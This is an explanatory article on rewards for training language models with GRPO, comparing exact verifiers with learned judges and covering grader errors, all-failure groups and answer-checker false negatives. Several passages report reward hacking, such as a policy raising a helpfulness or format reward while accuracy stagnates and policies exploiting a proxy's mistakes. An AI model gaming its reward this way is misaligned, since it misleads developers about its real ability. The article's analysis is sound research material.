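# Learned judges and exact verifiers as rewards for training language models: when partial credit helps, and what errors it rewards

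## How rewards train a language model, and what assigns them

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and an optimisation step adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, often to improve its reasoning in mathematics, programming and science. The method requires a grader but no worked solutions for the model to imitate. The model can learn only those differences between better and worse attempts that the grader's scores reflect.

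Graders are either exact verifiers or learned judges. An exact verifier is a program that returns pass or fail after comparing a final answer with a reference answer, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof. It is called exact because it follows fixed rules, but it still makes mistakes. A learned judge is a trained model that scores a response, and it can give partial credit, meaning a score between fail and full marks. Researchers have found that in some settings a judge trains a better model than an exact verifier does, even though the judge makes more errors. The judge may give a useful signal on problems where every attempt fails, and it may accept correct answers that the verifier rejects. It also accepts some wrong answers, and training reinforces those as well.

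### One training step

The language model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy is given problems, called prompts, and writes a group of responses to each. It samples each word at random from its own probabilities, so the responses differ. A grader scores every response, and an update then makes some responses more likely and others less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of the models that made this method popular, reports that the model R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question.

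Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common way of turning the scores into an update. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*. The older method it modifies trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group as its baseline. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

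A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight responses and two pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. (This follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which writes out the standard deviation with division by the group size. Dividing by seven instead of eight changes the figures slightly.) Each passing response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

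A rarer success gets a larger advantage. If only one response in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65; if seven pass, each gets +0.38 and the lone failure gets −2.65. When all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation puts extra weight on questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Some researchers leave the division out for that reason. The lone success in eight would then get +0.88 instead of +2.65, which the book describes as a drawback because a rare correct answer to a hard question may be just what the policy should learn from.

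GRPO divides each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, multiplies this ratio by the advantage, and adjusts the weights to raise the average of these products. The two policies differ because developers often sample in bulk. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had changed fifteen times by the last batch. GRPO also clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to move a response's probability very far based on one batch, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

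Only the differences between rewards within a group affect the update. Adding ten points to every reward changes nothing, so a grader influences training through how it ranks the responses to one problem and how far apart it scores them. Partial credit changes these differences. If a judge gives a score of 0.5 to one of the six failures above, that response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +0.44, and the update now makes the response more likely.

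A single score also covers the whole response. In the basic version, as Shao and colleagues describe it, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the response's advantage, so a mistake in a passing solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. They also tried scoring each step, which makes a token's advantage the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. In the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) attribute the difficulty of working out which part of a response earned its reward to giving the reward only at the end.

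### Where the reward comes from

Graders differ in their inputs and outputs. The first three in the table are exact verifiers, and the rest are learned judges.

| Source of reward | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Final answer, reference answer | Pass or fail |
| Unit tests | Program, test inputs with expected results | Pass or fail |
| Proof checker | Formal proof, formal statement | Pass or fail |
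| Reward model | Problem, whole response | One number |
| Process reward model | Problem, response divided into steps | A score for each step |
| Prompted judge with reference | Problem, response, reference answer | A verdict or grade |
| Prompted judge without reference | Problem, response | A verdict or grade |
| Rubric | Problem, response, list of criteria | A score per criterion, then a combined score |

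An answer checker has to find the final answer before it can compare it, so DeepSeek required R1-Zero to put answers in a specified format, such as inside a box. The checker may then match the characters exactly, allow a numerical tolerance or use symbolic algebra. Code is checked with tests, which another model may help write. For part of its programming data, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, then filtered the results using submissions already known to be right or wrong. Proof checkers such as Lean work on mathematics written in a formal language. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem.

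A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the standard assumption that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the model's score and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−x). A response that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Since the formula contains only the difference between two scores, the data do not fix a zero point, and a score of 3 means little without the score of another response to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues note that GRPO suits such models well because it also compares responses to the same question.

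Two reward models that take the same kind of input and return the same kind of score can measure different things, depending on their training data. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a score for a whole response may represent the correctness of the final answer, human preference or some task-specific quality.

*ScalePRM* (2025) shows how similar the designs are in practice. Its outcome model reads a problem, a solution, and a question asking whether the answer is correct, then outputs yes or no. Its process reward model reads the same problem and solution and outputs "correct" or "incorrect" for every step, then a final verdict. A third version writes a rationale before each step's verdict. All three are language models that generate text, so a process reward model differs from a prompted judge mainly in having been trained for the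 job.

A reference answer lets the judge compare two answers instead of working out for itself whether the response is right, which may be as hard as solving the problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using a judge with a reference for questions that have a free-form correct answer, and without one for tasks like creative writing. In an example prompt from *DeepSeek-R1*, the judge has to write an analysis and then choose one of two labels. "Correct" requires agreement with the reference in reasoning as well as conclusion, while "incorrect" covers major errors. A response with the right conclusion and a small flaw in the middle fits neither definition, so the judge has to decide which label to give it.

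A rubric splits a judgement into separate criteria. For a medical answer, it might give weighted credit for naming the likely diagnosis, warning about a drug interaction and recommending a follow-up. This gives partial credit in a form that people can inspect. It also adds a way to fail, since the judge may apply every criterion properly while the list omits something important. Gupta and Joshi distinguish omitted criteria from misapplied ones because a better judge fixes only the misapplied ones.

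### DeepSeek's choice of rules

Shao and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, first ran GRPO with a learned reward model whose training labels came from checking answers by rule. In their tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, scoring each step worked better than scoring the whole response. A year later, DeepSeek replaced the learned reward model with rule-based accuracy rewards to train R1-Zero to reason, and added a reward for placing its reasoning between set tags. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

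*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for avoiding learned rewards in reasoning tasks. First, in large-scale training the policy finds ways to gain reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure, which is called reward hacking. Second, retraining the judge to keep up takes more compute and complicates the process. For process reward models, the paper adds that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to label reliably.

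The paper's plotted evidence of reward hacking is narrower than the approach it supports. The plot shows a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores rose while the trained model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. That reward model wasn't built to check code, so the result is weak evidence against judges that grade correctness. The same paper lists language models that compare an answer with a reference as a robust source of reward, alongside rules, at least when the answer is short and well defined.

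### Counting a grader's mistakes

A false positive is a wrong response that the grader rewards as correct. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Take an invented judge that grades 1,000 responses, 400 of them correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong responses | 120 | 480 | 600 |

Recall is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, here 360 of 400, or 90%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, 120 of 600, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 360 of 480, or 75%.

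Precision depends on the policy as well as the judge. If the same judge has the same error rates on harder problems, where only 40 of 1,000 responses are correct, it accepts 36 correct responses and 192 wrong ones. Its precision falls to 16%. A judge that seems adequate on ordinary problems can therefore reward mostly wrong answers on the hardest ones, where an exact verifier helps least.

Within a group, each mistake by the judge changes every response's advantage. In the earlier example, two of the eight responses are correct. If the judge wrongly passes one of the six failures, that response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the advantage of each correct response falls from +1.73 to +1.29. If the judge instead rejects one of the correct responses, that response gets an advantage of −0.38, and training makes it less likely. Gupta and Joshi show that when errors depend only on whether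 a response is correct, they multiply the gap in expected reward between correct and wrong responses by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. For the invented judge, that factor is 0.7. The formula does not hold when errors also depend on other features of a response, as real errors often do.

These definitions assume that the judge either accepts or rejects a response. When a judge gives partial credit, what counts as a false positive depends on the score chosen as the threshold for acceptance. Leniency, the tendency to accept wrong responses or give them substantial credit, is often the more useful term for such judges.

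### Right, sound and faithful

A response may be called "correct" because its final answer is right, or only if its solution is also sound. For example, one response simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the solution is unsound because its stated steps do not justify the answer. Another response divides both numbers by 16 and gets the same answer with a sound solution.

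A solution can also be judged on its faithfulness, meaning whether the stated steps produced the answer. If the model recalled 1/4 from its training text and then wrote the division by 16 as a presentable explanation, the solution is sound but unfaithful. A model that actually cancelled the sixes and wrote that down has described its reasoning faithfully, even though the reasoning is bad.

An answer checker tests only whether the answer is right, so all of the responses above pass. R1-Zero's accuracy reward likewise placed no constraint on the reasoning. A process reward model or a judge that reads the full solution can try to assess whether the reasoning is sound, and a proof checker enforces soundness because it checks the steps themselves. A grader that has only the text cannot determine whether the reasoning is faithful, because the model could have written the same words whether or not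 it reached its answer that way. Pan and colleagues nevertheless list faithful intermediate steps among the goals of reward design.

What counts as an error also depends on the standard. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but a true positive if the designer wanted only the answer. An error rate means little unless the reader knows which standard the researchers used.

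### When one reward outperforms another

One reward outperforms another if the policy trained on it reaches higher true accuracy, given the same starting model, the same problems, and the same number of responses and updates. True accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems outside the training set, measured independently of the rewards being compared.

Training reward is no substitute for measuring accuracy, because it can rise while accuracy barely changes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on questions about charts with a reward for format alone. Its reward grew to 4.7 times the starting value, while its accuracy grew to only 1.1 times. Rewards from exact verifiers can also be inflated. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, unit tests that accepted wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy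 on held-out problems differed by 0.20.

Testing a model's true accuracy requires a separate grader. Gupta and Joshi found that the same training method scored differently in papers that used different graders for this test. They recommend that researchers identify the evaluation grader separately from the one used in training. If the evaluation grader checks only final answers, a gain in accuracy means that the model gets more answers right, but its reasoning may not have improved.

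## Why pass-or-fail rewards often teach nothing

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so the policy learns nothing from a problem when an exact verifier passes every response or fails every response. Every advantage is then zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, but software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) We call such a group uniform, and a group with at least one pass and one failure mixed.

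How often groups are uniform depends on the policy's success rate on the problem. If each response passes with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G responses is uniform with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that gives:

| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight pass | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | about 0 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | about 0 | 7.7% |
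| 10% | 43.0% | about 0 | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | about 0 | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 99% | about 0 | 92.3% | 7.7% |

At a 1% success rate, the policy has to write about 13 groups, or just over 100 responses, to get one that contains both passes and failures. Such groups are equally rare for problems it solves 99% of the time, but it has little left to learn from those.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the training signal from a problem drops abruptly to zero when no response passes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a simple formula for the update from one problem. It starts with the average weight change that would make the passing responses more likely, subtracts the same average for the failing responses, and multiplies the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. For eight responses, that multiplier reaches its maximum of 0.5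 when four pass, and is still 0.33 when only one passes, but is zero when none does.

### How many groups are uniform in practice

Because problems differ in difficulty, estimates based on a policy's average success rate understate how many groups of attempts are uniform, meaning that all pass or all fail. Suppose a policy always solves half of its training problems and never solves the other half. Every group of eight attempts at a problem is then uniform, whereas under 1% would be if the policy had a 50% chance of solving each problem.

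Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the true share of uniform groups is never lower than the share calculated from the average success rate. They also logged 800 groups of four responses during one training run on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. If every problem had a 25% success rate, roughly the model's score before training, 32% of the groups would have been uniform. In fact, 69% were uniform, with all four responses failing in 55% of groups and all four passing in 14%.

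They call this loss of signal gradient starvation. To test whether it matters, they changed only the advantages, giving every pass +1 and every failure −1 instead of comparing each response with its group's average. Uniform groups then also produce an update. In an all-failure group, this update makes every response that the policy wrote less likely. Because probabilities add up to one, the lost probability moves to other responses, and on average some of it goes to correct ones.

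Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 25.5% before training. After 200 steps with groups of four, it averaged 28.4% over seven runs with the usual advantages and 73.8% with the fixed ones. Groups of eight are less often uniform, and with them the model reached 81.7% using the usual advantages and 85.8% using the fixed ones. The recovery with groups of eight is good evidence for the diagnosis, although those runs also used a different length limit and batching.

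The model probably learned less reasoning than these numbers suggest. The runs with groups of four cut responses off at 256 tokens. When Nie and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens and sampled answers from the untrained model on 200 of the test questions, 81.4% were right. The model could already solve most of these problems, so much of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit and in the expected format. Under the longer limit, the gap between the two trained models shrinks to 7.9 points (93.2% against 85.3%). On MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems, the fixed advantages did slightly worse with groups of eight, at 29.3% against 32.3% over three runs. Uniform groups can therefore badly slow training when groups are small, but a method that makes use of them won't necessarily produce a better model.

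*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every response failed and the model's relative performance. A worse model will fail more problems whatever the cause, so this is weaker evidence than the size of the correlation suggests.

Every response to a problem can also fail because of a training setting, even when the problem isn't too hard. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a first attempt at Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Every response failed because a 256-token limit cut it off before it finished. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3. Partial credit for the unfinished responses could have hidden the problem with the limit.

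Verma also nearly cancelled a healthy run. A 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition mathematics, and about 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. In the steps with mixed groups, the average reward was 0.48 and the model was improving steadily. Verma advises logging the shares of all-failure and all-pass groups separately from the start, because the average reward doesn't show either share.

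### Scoring an all-failure group

Partial credit can give different rewards to responses that would all get the same pass-or-fail reward. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, and a learned judge gives four of them 0.1, two of them 0.2, one 0.3 and one 0.5. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.132. The table shows the resulting advantages, and then what happens when the judge keeps the same ranking but the scores have a hundredth of the spread.

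| Responses | Score | Advantage | Score, a hundredth of the spread | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.1 | −0.76 | 0.199 | −0.76 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| One | 0.3 | +0.76 | 0.201 | +0.76 |
| One | 0.5 | +2.27 | 0.203 | +2.27 |

An exact verifier would have produced no update here, but the judge produces a large one that makes a wrong response much more likely. This can still help. If the response that scored 0.5 set up the right equation and made an error in the last line, reinforcing it makes the right equation more common, and some later response may get the last line right as well. The error is also reinforced, because the score covers the whole response.

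The last two columns show the drawback of dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the scores. A difference of 0.004 between the best and worst responses then moves the policy as much as a difference of 0.4. In an extreme case where seven responses score 0.200 and one scores 0.201, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +2.65, exactly what the only correct response in a group of eight would get from an exact verifier. Without the division, the first would get +0.0009 and the second +0.875, which reflects the differences in scores much better.

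Small differences between a judge's scores may be mostly noise. If the noise is random, its effects tend to cancel over many groups, and the main harm is slower and less stable training. A consistent bias is worse because its effects add up. If the judge scores longer responses a thousandth higher than shorter ones, all else being equal, then every group in which nothing else separates the scores pushes the policy towards longer responses.

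In a mixed group, the correct responses usually score well above the rest, which limits the effect of such a bias. When every response in a group fails, the judge alone sets the direction of the update. This happens in 92% of groups on problems with a 1% success rate and eight samples per group. A developer who adds a judge to make these problems useful for training therefore relies on it most where the exact verifier provides no check.

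### A good ranking can still teach slowly

Uniform groups are the extreme case of a more general problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study it through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward spreads the responses that the current policy is likely to produce. For a given policy and prompt, it is

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − E[r(y)])²]

where y is a response sampled from the policy, r(y) is its reward, and E is the average over all the responses that the policy might write. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses sampled independently.

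Developers usually evaluate reward models by accuracy, which here means the share of response pairs that a model ranks in the right order, rather than by the variance of the scores. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high variance. For example, a judge that scores three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order has perfect accuracy but almost no variance.

Razin and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. Low variance slows training because it shrinks the gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the policy. The higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training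 starts. The bound applies whether the increase is measured by the true reward or by the one used in training.

For an exact verifier that gives 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.0099 at 1%. If the success rate on every training problem fell from 50% to 1%, the lower bound on training time would grow by a factor of about 2.9. The real delay could be far longer, because this is only a minimum and because the theorem assumes exact gradients, averaged over every response the policy could write. A policy that learns from eight samples per problem can also be slowed by uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward.

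A pass-or-fail reward has the largest possible variance of any reward between 0 and 1 with the same average. At a 50% success rate, no judge scoring on that scale can produce a higher variance than an exact verifier, but at a 1% success rate a judge easily can. The first set of judge's scores in the table above has a variance of 0.0175, nearly twice the verifier's. The variance argument therefore supports partial credit on problems that the policy almost always fails, but gives little reason to use it on problems of medium difficulty.

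The second theorem is more striking but more artificial. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The slow one ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The fast one scores a single good response far above the rest and gets almost every other comparison wrong. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. It shows that such reward models exist but gives little indication of how common they are, and the same analysis finds both fast and slow reward models at almost any level of accuracy.

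To see whether this happens in practice, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on general chat prompts. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward for measuring progress, in place of human preferences. They then trained five proxy reward models on pairs of responses labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy itself. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but squeezed its scores together. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

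| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Proxy trained on none of the policy's responses | 0.314 | 0.587 |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. But with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

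After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combined measure of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because these figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of which was designed to be accurate but have low variance. A further test with public reward models showed that high variance alone is not enough. The model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

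This experiment compares learned judges with each other, on chat rather than reasoning. Even its "ground truth" was a reward model with continuous scores, so it could give two bad responses different scores, while an exact verifier would fail both. The results support the claim that a model can learn faster for a while from a less accurate judge. People sometimes cite them as evidence that a judge can beat the ground truth, but they don't show how any of these judges would compare with a pass-or-fail check. Testing that requires experiments that train on both kinds of verdict.

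### Which extra rewards leave the goal unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping, and have long known that it can go wrong. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

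In an example from Klassen's lecture slides on reward shaping (2016), an agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns a net 2 points and a move back still loses 1. The agent then gains 1 point for each round trip, so it can score more by moving back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal.

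Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. Give every state a number Φ, called its potential, which works like height on a hill. For a move from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, a move forward that earns 3 extra points loses them again on the way back, so circling gains nothing. They prove that a reward of this form never changes which policy is best. They also prove the converse: any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant, is also safe.)

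For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each new token is a move. When γ is 1, adding up the bonuses along a response cancels the intermediate potentials, leaving the final potential minus the starting one. All the responses in a group start from the same prompt, and the theorem requires a finished response to have a potential of zero. Every response therefore gets the same total bonus, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average. A bonus with this guarantee cannot provide a learning signal in an all-failure group when each response gets a single score. It could only help a method that assigns credit to separate steps.

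A judge's score for a finished response can provide a training signal for such a group because it differs between responses, but that difference also means the theorem doesn't protect it. If the judge's contribution is large enough, a well-written wrong response can earn more than a clumsy correct one, and the policy that earns the most reward is then no longer the one that solves the most problems. Knowing more about the rewards can make some protection possible again. For example, the judge's contribution can be capped below the gap between a pass and a fail.

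Verma describes a simple version of the failure in mathematics training. A developer adds a small reward for putting the answer in the requested format, hoping to give a struggling model something to learn from. The format reward rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. When every answer is wrong, only the format reward differs between responses, so the policy learns the format.

Training can also fall short of the best policy. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write programs in an invented language for a factory puzzle. The untrained model solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. They then rewarded the fraction of tests that a program passed. The best policy stayed the same, because a program still had to pass every test to earn full marks.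 The reward rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing all its tests.

Training worked when it used the graded reward first and then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, under 1% of programs passed. Then the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. The partial credit had trained the policy to occasionally write a complete solution, which gave the pass-or-fail reward successes to reinforce. A program computed the partial credit by running tests, so this result shows the value of a graded signal without a learned judge's errors.

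### Getting more out of the exact verifier

Partial credit is only one answer to uniform groups, and several others keep the exact verifier as the sole source of reward.

The most direct remedy is to discard uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system that drops every problem whose responses all pass or all fail, and samples new problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. Adding this filter to four other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any single change. This filter came last, so part of its gain may depend on the other changes.

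Filtering makes each batch more useful, but it often discards the hardest problems. Even with the 16 responses per problem that ByteDance used, the system discards a problem with a 1% success rate 85% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises this objection and argues that the filter concentrates training on problems of middling difficulty. Results also vary. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the filter increased the computation needed for each step and limited improvement after about step 75. The paper suggests that filtering may remove the correct responses and leave only bad ones to compare, but this is hard to reconcile with a rule that keeps or drops whole groups.

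*Reinforce-Ada* instead draws more samples for hard problems. At a 1% success rate, the policy needs 69 responses for an even chance of at least one success, and at 0.1% it needs 693. This quickly takes a lot of compute, and it also gives more weight to a lone pass. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a passing response has an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to passes, so a lone pass gets 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64. It gets the same weight even if it was a lucky guess or a verifier error.

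When the policy never succeeds, more sampling doesn't help, and the developer has to make the problems easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the policy the start of a worked solution and asks it to finish. Giving more of the solution makes the problem easier, so the trainer can adjust the amount until about half of the responses pass, where the signal is strongest. This method requires a worked solution for each problem, not just the final answer that a checker needs.

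Another option is to mix in easier problems of the same kind. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a map with ten branches, each ten points long, and asked for the path from the centre to a given end. The model never succeeded, and its success rate stayed at zero after ordinary training. When half of the training problems had five branches of five points each, it learned to solve the large maps too.

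Training on easier problems helped only when the model learned a method that also worked on the large maps. On maps with only two branches, it learned to try two and then commit to an answer. On maps with branches only two points long, it learned to look the answer up without searching. Neither method carried over. Training on a mix of all the sizes did work, which is useful because a developer often can't tell in advance which difficulty will transfer. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, so it is unclear how well this would work for mathematics or programming.

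Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two methods that score individual steps, and both failed on the large maps. These methods have a model continue from a step several times, and they score the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero, and the reward is as uniform as a pass-or-fail one. The researchers then generated the continuations with stronger models that could solve the large maps. About half of the steps now had non-zero advantages, but the policy still didn't learn the task, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models were too different from the policy for their successes to indicate which steps would help it.

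## Exact verifiers reject many correct answers

A learned judge can also train a better model than an exact verifier because it accepts correct answers that the verifier rejects. This advantage doesn't depend on partial credit, so a judge that returns only pass or fail can have it too. Suppose the reference answer is "(−∞, −5)" and the policy writes "k < −5". Both describe the same range, but a verifier with no rule for converting between the two notations marks the answer wrong, and GRPO then makes a correct solution less likely.

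If the program rejects every correct response to a problem, the whole group fails and the policy learns nothing from a problem it has already solved. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on hard mathematics problems. Early in training, a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected every response for 50% of the problems. When two language models re-marked the responses, that share fell to 35%, so about three in ten of the all-failure groups contained a correct answer.

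### How an answer checker works

An answer checker extracts the final answer from the response, converts it and the reference answer to a standard form, and compares the two, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Most checkers extract the answer by searching for a text pattern, such as a box or the words "The answer is". *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a long response may contain several candidate answers, including some that the policy later abandons, so the pattern may pick the wrong one. According to Gupta and Joshi, extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points. The checker can also damage an answer when parsing it. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that dropped the exponent from a boxed a². Parsing can damage reference answers too, and the report calls it crucial to put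 them in a box first.

Normalisation should remove differences that don't affect an answer's meaning. Chen and colleagues describe it as repairing small syntax errors, unifying the notation, simplifying the algebra and making units consistent. A program that skips one of these steps may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

Comparing an answer with the reference can itself require mathematical reasoning or an understanding of the question. The table shows correct answers that rule-based checkers rejected, taken from Xu and colleagues and from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

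| Reference answer | Policy's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 | One expression or two |
| (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) | Order of the solutions |
| π/4 | 45° | Radians or degrees |
| Number of ways to choose 4 items from n | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | Symbol or formula |
| A stopped clock shows the correct time more often. | stopped | Wording |

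No rule that compares only the model's answer with the reference answer can settle every case. If a question asks for all the solutions, "1, 2" and "2, 1" are the same answer, because a set has no order. If it asks for the coordinates of a point, they are different points. A judge that reads the question can tell whether order matters.

People can also disagree about what counts as correct. Xu and colleagues accept 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which a strict examiner might not. Their count of wrongly rejected answers therefore depends partly on how much rounding they allow.

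### How many correct answers checkers reject

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics collections. They used GPT-4o's labels as the reference for correctness, and these closely matched the judgements of two people on a sample of 1,000 responses. The table shows each checker's recall on responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

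| Checker | Recall on mathematics (average) | Recall on general science |
|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 |

All three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, so nearly every answer they accepted was correct. On general science, where answers vary more in form, two of the three rejected over half of the correct responses. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, because strong models solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A checker that works well early in a project may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

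Xu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 250,000 problems and collected 226,000 that Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. This figure is a share of the rejected responses, whereas the false-negative rate is a share of the correct ones. The model wrote about a million responses in total, so if Prime Verifier accepted most of the rest, it rejected roughly one correct response in ten, which is in line with what Huang and colleagues found.

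These errors tend to cluster on particular problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. Clustering makes the errors more harmful. A checker that rejected one correct response in ten at random would almost never reject all eight correct responses to a problem, but a checker that can't parse the reference answer may well do so.

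In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false negatives by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. Any rejection must therefore be an error, and nobody has to judge the answers. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-Verify had the lowest rate when set to read plain expressions, but accepted 79.9% in its default setting for LaTeX, the usual markup for mathematics. The two settings gave different results on half of the rewrites.

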